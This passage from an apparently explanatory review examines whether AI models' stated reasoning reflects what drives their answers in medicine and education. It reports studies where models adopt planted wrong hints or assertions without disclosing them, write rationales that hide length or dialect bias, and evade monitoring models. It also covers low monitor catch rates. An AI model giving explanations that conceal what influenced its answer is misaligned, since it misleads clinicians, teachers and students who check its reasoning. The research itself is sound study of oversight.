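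Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting an answer just because two models agree on it. MiniMax M2.5 and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. But two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. The measure probably counts different wordings of one idea as different concepts, so it can't show that the two models reasoned differently.

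### When the reasoning overlooks a change

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning as well as the answer. They edited details such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition, then checked whether the new detail appeared in the reasoning. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness into one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug as before.

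The 11 models with readable reasoning kept their answer and didn't mention the new detail in 72.9% of such edits. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference. The reasoning about mountain sickness is a real failure, because it describes a different question from the one asked, but the 72.9% figure doesn't show how many of the other cases were like it.

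Xu and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning itself and found that accuracy hardly changed. As in the experiments by Somov and colleagues, the models could still work from the question. Other medical models depend more on what they have written. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, changing one attribute in the stated reasoning altered between a third and a half of the answers that had been correct. According to the paper, the method of editing also matters. Presenting a false claim in a new message tests whether the model accepts it, while inserting the claim into the model's reasoning tests whether the model uses what it has written.

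### Telling the model the answer

Tests with suggested answers produced much clearer results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning along with the answer. When the hint was right, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%. The table gives the results for wrong hints.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
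|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

ChatGPT-5 switched to the wrong answer on 72 of the 100 questions, and the researchers' phrase search found no mention of the hint in any of its explanations. Chance can't explain so many switches to one option. The search would have missed a mention that was worded unusually, and the prompt gave the models no reason to doubt the hint. But a model that follows an instruction still shouldn't present the result as a medical judgement.

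Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, none of its 100 explanations mentioned it, even for the 11 questions on which the hint changed its answer. Claude may acknowledge a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with its own reading of the case. If so, a doctor would get no warning when a suggestion reinforced doubts the model already had.

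A subtler cue had no visible effect. The researchers put three solved examples before each question, and the correct answer in every example was B. When B was the wrong answer to the question itself, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Gemini was even more accurate when B was wrong (97%) than when it was right (80%), which the paper doesn't explain. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but there was apparently no influence to disclose.

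Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, put 1,804 medical questions to seven models, with and without cues. They used seven kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and the model's own alleged earlier answer. They scored each model on its accuracy without a cue, its resistance to cues, and its disclosure of the cues it followed. They then combined resistance and disclosure into a safety score and plotted it against accuracy. A model that scored equally well on both would lie on a line at 45 degrees. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, came closest to that line, at 43.81 degrees.

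The evidence for the reported "universal trade-off" between accuracy and safety is weak. The correlation was −0.53, but seven unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about one time in five, and the models' accuracy ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%.

Nor do the results show that accurate models are easier to mislead. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven, and it and OpenAI's other model, o4-mini-high, resisted cues about 10 percentage points better than the open-weight models. GPT-4o's weakness was disclosure, at 20% to 30%, compared with up to 84% for QwQ-32B. (As printed, the formula for disclosure would give zero to a model that never followed a cue. The published scores make sense only if Ji and colleagues divided by the number of cues followed.)

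### A false finding or a bare assertion?

A false statement in a patient's record can include a reason or only a conclusion. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two on the same 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, a collection described in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026). In that earlier test, misleading additions lowered average accuracy across 11 model set-ups from 71.1% to 38.0%.

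Each question came with a fabricated medical claim supporting a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a certain segment of the liver drains through the left bile duct system. Linzmayer and Elhadad also wrote a matching assertion with no medical content, such as "The correct answer is D." They added one or the other after the answer options and tested three models: a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and GPT-5.4, whose trace OpenAI withholds.

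The disclosure test used 1,153 questions in which the false claim reinterpreted something in the case and named no source. A language model judged whether each text mentioned the cue, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 97 of 100 samples.

| | R1 14B | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the targeted wrong answer** | | | |
| No cue | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Fabricated claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
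| Bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| **Visible response mentioned the cue** | | | |
| Fabricated claim | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |
| **Silent responses that gave the targeted answer** | | | |
| Fabricated claim | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Bare assertion | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated claim did, but the visible responses mentioned it much less often. The reasoning traces of the two open-weight models mentioned the cues in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the visible responses did.

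The last two rows show why a doctor can't interpret a cue's absence from a response without knowing what kind of cue it is. A model that relies on a false claim about bile ducts will normally state the claim, because the claim is its argument for the answer. If the response doesn't contain the claim, the model has probably rejected or ignored it. A bare assertion supplies no medical reasons, so a model that relies on one has to find its own, and its response can look complete without mentioning the assertion. Multiplying the rates for GPT-5.4 gives the share of all responses that adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue, which was about 53% with the assertion and 1% with the fabricated claim.

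Part of the difference in disclosure comes from the scoring. A response counted as mentioning the fabricated claim if it repeated the claim, even as established medical knowledge. It had to refer to the suggestion itself to count as mentioning the assertion. The doctor can't learn from a repeated claim that something in the record misled the model, but she can check the claim.

The bus driver's triage note is closer to the bare assertion, since "?heart attack" names a diagnosis without a supporting finding. The assertion's effect also varied with the source cited. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it cited a clinical guideline, 53 when it cited nobody, and only 4 when it cited the patient. The benchmark didn't assign sources to questions at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. Ji and colleagues found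 that guideline cues had little effect on the models they tested, so the influence of an apparent authority may depend heavily on the model or the wording.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also ran the control that the removal studies lacked. They re-asked R1 14B 444 questions it had answered correctly, without any cue. It got them wrong 20.5% of the time, which shows how often a small model's answer can change without a cue. But it gave the targeted wrong answer in only 5.2% of these reruns, compared with 69.4% after the fabricated claim and 86.0% after the assertion.

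### When the cue takes effect

The two cues may also act at different points in the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 traces, 20 for each kind of cue, in which R1 14B reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They then removed the cue and resampled from successive points in each trace, as Macar and colleagues had done with the professor's opinion. The probability of the wrong answer reached 50% about 35% of the way through the typical trace for fabricated claims, and about 72% of the way through for bare assertions.

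One interpretation is that a false claim shapes the reasoning from early on, while a model that has been told the answer reasons more or less normally and then changes its conclusion to match. If so, a reader might notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. But the researchers didn't run the same test on traces written without a cue, and they acknowledge that models may ordinarily settle on an answer late. The traces for fabricated claims are also unusual, because R1 nearly always mentions a fabricated claim when it follows one.

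### Can a second model detect the influence?

Linzmayer and Elhadad then used GPT-4.1 mini as a monitor. They gave it the question without the cue, along with either the trace or the visible response, and it scored how likely it was that something other than the medical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of answers written without a cue.

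| Text the monitor read | Corrupted answers caught, general instructions | With a description of warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trace | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, response | 9% | 23% |
| R1 14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1 14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

The warning signs included deferring to a source that isn't in the case and drawing a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning supports. The researchers drew up this list from the same data they used to test the monitor, so the higher figures may not hold for new cases. With general instructions, the trace helped the monitor a lot with GPT-OSS-120B but not with R1, so access to a trace helps only if the model writes traces that a monitor can use.

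A false-alarm rate of 5% can also make most warnings false when few answers are corrupted. If cues had corrupted 100 of 10,000 answers, the best monitor would flag 78 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so about six in every seven warnings would be false.

The monitor in the experiment read a copy of the case without the triage note, so it could recognise a claim that had no basis in the case. But a hospital would have only the record that the chatbot read, which includes the note. A monitor reading that record would treat the suspected heart attack as part of the case, and might have no reason to flag an answer that agreed with it.

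### What physicians and laypeople thought of the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated each answer's logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, sense of urgency and potential for harm on a scale of 1 to 5. Ten laypeople rated how easy each answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed. Neither group knew which model wrote each answer.

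The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, giving ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, with averages between 3.83 and 3.98. Their trust in an answer had almost no correlation with the physicians' accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5 and Claude, and a moderate correlation of 0.47 for Gemini. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT-5's more accurate answers harder to understand.

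The groups were small, and their members agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness scores. None of the five scales the physicians used concerns how the model reached its answer, although the researchers present the ratings as an assessment of faithfulness.

### From exam questions to patient records

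All the experiments that measured influence on the models' answers used exam-style questions. Jiang and colleagues cite Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that a leading model's success on exam items only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and that the ranking of models could reverse. Faithfulness on exam questions may be an equally weak predictor of faithfulness on real cases, because a patient's record differs from an exam question in ways that could affect it.

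A planted cue appears once, in the last line of the prompt. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that in a real record, staff may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. The repetition could make the mistake more persuasive, but a long record may also contain more evidence against it than an exam question does. About 7% of the 8,627 questions also refer to an image that the models never received, and the missing evidence may have made them more likely to accept a suggested answer.

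In a patient's notes, the nearest equivalent to "The correct answer is D" is a colleague's suspected diagnosis, which is often right and which a good doctor would take into account. When Linzmayer and Elhadad supplied true cues, all three models chose the right answer more than 88% of the time, whereas R1 was right only 47% of the time without a cue. A model that ignored every suggestion would lose that benefit. The hospital needs to know whether its chatbot gives the triage nurse's suspicion the right weight, and a test with only false cues can't show that.

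The question mark in "?heart attack" also matters, because it marks the diagnosis as only possible. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), as described by Jiang and colleagues, found that models preserved the degree of uncertainty in clinical documents less than half the time, sometimes turning a possible finding into a definite one. A chatbot might mention the triage note but misreport it as a confirmed diagnosis, and a simple count of disclosures would miss that error.

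For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often a hospital's chatbot would be misled. The difference between the two kinds of cue is more likely to hold in hospitals, because it depends on what each cue gives the model to write about. A suspected diagnosis can change the model's answer without leaving a gap in its explanation, whether the model is reading an exam question or a patient's notes.

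Jiang and colleagues compared existing tests of clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the least well covered of the six aspects they considered. They identified only one clinical removal study, that of Afolabi and colleagues. (They missed the one by Bolla and colleagues, and a single reviewer did the screening.) They found no test of faithfulness in which a model writes a diagnosis in its own words, or works through a record built up over many visits, where a later entry may overrule an earlier one. They also found no clinical study that altered a model's internal computations to see how these affect the answer, or compared them with the reasoning the model wrote. (The pre-eclampsia graph by Lindsey and colleagues comes close, but it covers a single case.)

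Jiang and colleagues recommend extending the removal experiments to free-text lists of possible diagnoses. These lists are closer to what a doctor would ask for, but they are harder to compare than letters from A to E. For example, deleting the triage note might move "heart attack" from first place to third while leaving the same diagnoses on the list. Researchers would have to decide whether that counts as a change.

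## What do a model's reasons tell teachers and students?

A teacher who has a chatbot mark essays usually gets a score and a rationale, a short text giving reasons for the score. She may use the rationale to check the score, and her students may use it to decide what to improve. If a student got 3 out of 6 because his essay was short, but the rationale criticises his argument, he will work on the wrong thing.

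### Do the reasons sound like a human rater's?

Researchers can check a model's rationales by comparing them with an experienced rater's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, using 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese in response to a question from an Advanced Placement exam. A certified rater and seven models each scored the emails from 0 to 6 and gave reasons. The researchers converted each rationale into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the models' lists were to the rater's on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match).

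Models that agreed more closely with the rater's scores didn't always give more similar reasons. GPT-4o agreed most closely, but when it and the rater gave the same score, the average similarity of their rationales was only 0.45. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the scores much less closely, yet its average similarity was 0.60.

Hua and colleagues write that rationales were consistently more similar when the scores matched. Their figures show this for only one of the seven models, Gemini 1.5. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point. The groups are small, so the differences may mean little, but the pattern isn't surprising, because two raters can notice the same strengths and mistakes and still disagree about how much they matter.

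Even if a model's rationale perfectly matched a rater's, it wouldn't show why the model gave its score. The researchers had supplied the models with the official scoring guidelines and marked examples, some of which the same rater had scored. The guidelines tell raters to consider whether the student completed the task, how coherent the email is, and how good the language is. Any competent rationale will discuss those things, and a model that scored the emails by length alone could still write one. Similarity to a rater therefore measures how plausible a rationale is, and Hua and colleagues go too far when they treat it as evidence of similar underlying reasoning.

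### Deleting the sentences a model names

Researchers can also test a rationale by deleting the passages it names, as they did with medical questions. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using transcripts of maths lessons in American elementary schools. Nine language models scored the quality of the teacher's feedback to pupils in each 15-minute segment, on a scale from 1 to 7. In response to a separate prompt, they listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers deleted these sentences one after another and had the same model score what remained.

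For comparison, they trained eight smaller models of an older type on segments that experts had scored. They used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced each of these models' scores, and deleted those sentences in the same way. The table shows the average fall in score per deleted sentence for six of the models. A negative number means the score rose.

| Model | Who or what chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
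|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Deleting all ten sentences that Qwen3 235B named lowered its score by about 0.39 points, more than deleting any list from SHAP did. Deleting the ten that Mistral Small named lowered its score by about 0.03 points, hardly more than deleting random sentences did.

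Across all the models tested, the average fall per sentence was 0.018 with SHAP and 0.017 with the language models' own lists. These figures don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful. The researchers also used SHAP only on the smaller models, so a larger fall could mean that SHAP chose better sentences or that the smaller models react more strongly to any important deletion.

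Another weakness of the measure is that rises and falls in the score cancel out. Suppose a model correctly names one sentence in which the teacher asks a good follow-up question and another in which she brushes a pupil off. Deleting the first lowers the score and deleting the second raises it, so the average change could be zero even though both sentences mattered.

A test that swapped sentences between the models gives better evidence against the language models' lists. SHAP's lists and the language models' lists shared only one or two sentences out of ten. When the researchers deleted the sentence that SHAP had ranked first for one of the smaller models, the language models' scores often shifted sharply. So the language models were probably leaving out sentences that had a large effect on their own scores. Deleting sentences that the language models had named made little difference to the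 smaller models' scores. This is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since an accurate account of Qwen's score needn't apply to BERT's.

None of the 17 models judged teaching well. On average, their ratings were at least as far from the expert's as if they had given every segment the middle rating. A faithful explanation of one of these ratings would show a teacher what influenced the model, but it wouldn't give her a good reason to change how she teaches.

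### Does the model judge each criterion separately?

Many rationales comment on each criterion in a rubric, such as grammar, vocabulary or cohesion. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, investigated whether models' internal scoring is also divided by criterion. They had 25 open-weight base models, with up to about 10 billion parameters, score 75 pieces of writing from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. Base models have learned to continue text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions.

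The models' activations did contain information about quality. On the longest of the three writing tasks, probes at the best layer accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in human scores. On the shortest, where answers averaged about 47 words, the figure was 43%.

To look for the separate criteria, the researchers took 26 highly rated pieces and had another model spoil each one on a single criterion at a time. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" when the target was grammar, and "Three tuors will be given" when it was spelling. Two trained raters, working separately, correctly identified the spoiled criterion in all 104 altered pieces. For each criterion, the researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the originals and the spoiled copies to get a pattern. These patterns were partly distinct in the two longer tasks.

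They then added the patterns to a model's activations while it scored a spoiled piece. They reasoned that if the criteria work as separate controls, the grammar pattern should do more than the vocabulary pattern to restore the score of a piece with bad grammar. But on average, the matching pattern raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of its effect. The pattern for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect overall, whatever was wrong with the piece. The pattern for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

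Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control rather than six independent ones. But a model that judged each criterion separately and added up the results could behave the same way. If it rated the vocabulary higher, the total would rise by the same amount whether the grammar was good or bad. The experiment measured only the overall score, so it can't rule this out. Researchers could test it by asking for a separate mark on each criterion. If the model judges the criteria separately, the grammar pattern should raise the grammar mark without changing the vocabulary mark.

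A shared control might also come from human raters, whose overall impression of an essay tends to influence their marks for each criterion. A model may reproduce this halo effect. The researchers couldn't check, because humans had given the 75 pieces only overall scores.

The base models' scores correlated only modestly with the human scores (median 0.41), and none of the models wrote a rationale. A commercial chatbot may work differently. Still, a mark labelled "argument" may depend on more than the argument, and a teacher can test this without access to the model's activations.

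### Changing an essay but not its argument

Suppose a student argues that school should start an hour later, and the chatbot gives his argument 4 out of 6. His teacher wants to know whether the mark depends on the essay's length or on his dialect. She makes three copies:

- A longer copy repeats his existing points in another 150 words.
- A dialect copy uses the grammar of African American English. For instance, "students often fall asleep in first period" becomes "students be falling asleep in first period", where "be" means that it happens regularly.
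- A control copy rewords the same sentences in standard English.

All three copies keep his claim, his evidence and the order of his points, and a speaker of the dialect confirms that the meaning is the same. The teacher writes down that none of the changes should affect the mark for argument. A separate mark for standard written English could reasonably fall, if the rubric includes one. She then has the chatbot mark each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The results here are invented.

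| Version | Average mark for argument | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | Clear claim with relevant examples |
| Control | 4.1 | Clear claim with relevant examples |
| Longer | 4.7 | Thorough, well-developed argument |
| Dialect | 3.5 | Reasoning is sometimes hard to follow |

If the marks for a version typically vary by about half a point, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Length and dialect each changed the mark by 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The control copy got the same mark as the original, so rewording alone doesn't explain the lower mark for dialect.

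Neither effect is visible in the chatbot's comments, which present repetition in the longer copy as development and unfamiliar grammar in the dialect copy as poor reasoning. Each comment would look sensible to a teacher who saw only that version. A student who believed the comment on the dialect copy would rewrite an argument that was already clear. As with the hospital's patients, one essay isn't enough for a general conclusion.

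### What a student can learn from an explanation

A student who asks how to solve a problem usually wants to understand the subject, not the model, so the explanation has to be correct and clear but doesn't have to be faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 misdescribed its own calculation, but the method works, and a child could use it to add 47 and 38. A faithful explanation would have been less useful, because few children could learn to add by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit.

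The difference matters if the student uses the explanation to judge the model. Someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, so the student might expect the model to be just as reliable with longer sums, but it used another method and may not be. He can rely on the explanation for his homework if he or his teacher can check it, but it gives him little reason to trust the model's next answer.

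### Using explanations to find bad exam questions

An explanation can be useful even when the answer is wrong. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser (2026) and her team gave five models 114 practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing exam in German, French and Italian. The models' average accuracy ranged from 64% to 87%. The researchers then gave the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the questions they had got wrong and asked for new answers with explanations. On 20 of these questions, at least one of the two models was wrong again. Two doctors and a final-year medical student read the explanations.

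One question described a 4-year-old boy with eczema who had received all the vaccinations in the Swiss schedule, and asked which additional one he needed. The official answer was chickenpox. GPT-4o chose influenza, but correctly pointed out that the schedule already included chickenpox. The question was written before the schedule changed in 2023, and the change left it with no correct option. The reviewers found three ambiguous questions in this way.

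They could check the explanation's claim about chickenpox against the vaccination schedule, and the claim was useful even though GPT-4o's answer, influenza, was wrong. They didn't need to know why GPT-4o had chosen influenza. Its argument for that answer was poor, since it included the false conclusion that the vaccine also prevents bacterial skin infections.

Explanations can also show that a question depends on local practice. In another case, a 2-year-old had just had a seizure, probably from a fever. Claude recommended going straight to an emergency centre, arguing that a first seizure needs urgent investigation. The official answer was to see the family doctor the same day, which is possible in Switzerland but not everywhere. The reviewers thought exam candidates might reasonably debate this question too.

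The study doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody reviewed the same questions without them. Two doctors might have spotted an outdated vaccination question anyway. The method also misses some faults, because the team examined only questions that the models got wrong. If a model had learned the old schedule and given the outdated answer, it would have counted as correct, and the team wouldn't have examined the question.

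Many other explanations gave correct facts that didn't support the answer. When the instructions were in English, this accounted for 9 of Claude's 13 errors and 5 of GPT-4o's 12. One question was about a boy who had cut his finger and couldn't bend either of its two outer joints. Claude correctly explained that a different tendon bends each joint and that neither tendon could be working properly, but it answered that he had cut only the deep one.

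Strasser classes this as a reasoning error, though the paper cautions that its categories describe the apparent logic of a text, regardless of what produced it. The explanation can't have led to the answer, because the answer comes first in the printed response. Claude may have picked the wrong option and then written out the standard anatomy, which happened to contradict it. A student who follows the anatomy will notice the contradiction and can work out the right answer from the explanation, but one who reads only the first line will learn something false.

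### Asking a model to explain models

Doctors who teach with these systems might also ask a model about its own workings. For *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026) asked GPT-o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, for examples of how knowing a language model's architecture could help doctors interpret its output. It suggested five topics, including why answers can sound like a textbook and why a model might propose an improbable disease. The researchers then searched for published cases that fitted the topics, using Consensus.app, an AI-assisted search engine for research papers, and chose two studies as illustrations.

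In one of them, researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to describe a stroke patient using the International Classification of Functioning, a standard set of codes for health and disability. ChatGPT-4 entered the left hand in the category for damaged body structures. The correct entry was the right precentral gyrus, a part of the brain that controls movement.

GPT-o1's general explanation for errors of this kind was that, in unfamiliar cases, a model's attention could be misdirected and other parts of the network might then produce invented content. Fuellen and colleagues suggest a simpler hypothesis, that ChatGPT-4 may have lacked, or failed to use, the information that this category is for the original site of the damage rather than the part of the body where the effects appear.

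The simpler hypothesis is better because it makes a clear prediction. If someone states the rule in the prompt, ChatGPT-4 should enter the brain as the answer, and it should also get similar cases right, such as a hand weakened by a damaged nerve in the neck. GPT-o1's explanation is much harder to test. Attention plays a part in everything these models write, so anyone can blame it for an error afterwards. The paper also uses attention to explain why ChatGPT-4 picked out the relevant details and recommended suitable therapies for the same patient.

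The journal published two referees' reports on the first version of Fuellen's paper. Yavuz Selim Kıyak, who studies medical education, did not approve it. He objected that the argument was circular, because the system under study also supplied the evidence. The study included no clinicians, no comparison group and no measure of anyone's performance, so it couldn't show that knowing about a model's architecture helps doctors judge its answers. He added that a search engine can find relevant papers but can't validate GPT-o1's claims. The other referee, Craig Webster, approved the paper with reservations. Citing Lindsey and colleagues, he pointed out that models often describe a textbook method when they have done something else.

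The circularity objection is stronger against some of GPT-o1's claims than others. Engineers have published detailed descriptions of how language models are built, so readers can check GPT-o1's general statements against them, as the reviewers in Switzerland checked the claim about chickenpox. But these descriptions don't explain why ChatGPT-4 entered the wrong code for one patient. Kıyak's point about clinicians and outcomes applies to the whole paper.

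In the third version, from November 2026, Fuellen and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge the circularity, describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses, and warn against reading GPT-o1's replies as evidence about its internal mechanisms. But the abstract still calls theoretical understanding "crucial" for responsible use in medicine, a claim the study didn't test.

Some of the hypotheses are worth testing. One, generated by GPT-o1, is that a model may propose a rare disease because the patient has one distinctive symptom, even if the disease is very unlikely. Researchers could keep the symptoms the same and change the patient's region from one where the disease is common to one where it hardly occurs. If the model ranks the disease just as highly in both, its ranking probably doesn't account for how common the disease is. Researchers could also test whether knowing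 about this tendency helps doctors by teaching it to half of a group and comparing how many of the model's wrong diagnoses each half catches.

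## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

The bus driver's doctor must decide whether to accept the chatbot's diagnosis, and until a scan comes back she may have little to go on besides its explanation. Researchers measure three outcomes to test whether explanations help with such decisions. Trust is how confident people say they are in the model's answer. Accuracy is how often their final decision is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

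Trust is a poor substitute for the other two, since people may trust more and less accurate models about equally, as laypeople did in Afolabi and colleagues' study. Average accuracy can also mislead. As an invented example, suppose doctors judge 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
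| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 72 | 82 |

The explanations raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, because most answers are right and the doctors accept more of them. But the doctors also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 8. If the model were right only half the time and the doctors accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the explanations would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%.

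### Lay users and students

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

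| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, but only because people accepted more of the right answers. People also accepted more of the wrong answers, though that increase is small enough to be chance. The results make it unlikely that explanations helped people reject errors. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, 65.3% wanted to ask one when there was no explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% when there was an explanation.

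People accepted so many wrong answers partly because of the questions. The researchers had picked ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what people already believed.

Participants rejected more wrong answers when they were given sources, even though they opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this benefit. Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

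*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation by asking 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

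People who saw R1's reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, while people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% and 54.2%. The trace made people more likely to accept right answers but not wrong ones, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better fits the one-sided arguments that another model wrote afterwards in support of R1's answer. People who saw those arguments accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones.

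Another group saw arguments both for and against the answer. They accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers in the experiment. Showing both sides is promising because it gives readers reasons to doubt the answer as well as to believe it. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be chance.

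The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which R1 hadn't written, and for only 56.5% of R1's actual traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted a larger share of the answers than when they didn't (86.7% versus 35.6%) but judged a smaller share correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%). Feeling that they understood the model therefore didn't mean they had judged its answer well.

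### Radiologists with right and wrong advice

Doctors know far more about their subject than these participants did, so an explanation might help them more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without a model. The others got advice from GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

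The researchers kept GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The table shows how often its top-ranked diagnosis was correct and how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Advice that was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
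| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over control group, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only step-by-step explanations produced a clear improvement over working alone. They also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Radiologists who followed right advice got the diagnosis right, but those who rejected wrong advice could still make a different mistake, so the figures for following advice don't give the accuracy when the advice was wrong.

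Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and override the model's errors. The comparison with the ranked list fits this account, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25% to 31% of the time with hardly any explanation. They also didn't seem to penalise bad reasoning. When a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it wasn't.

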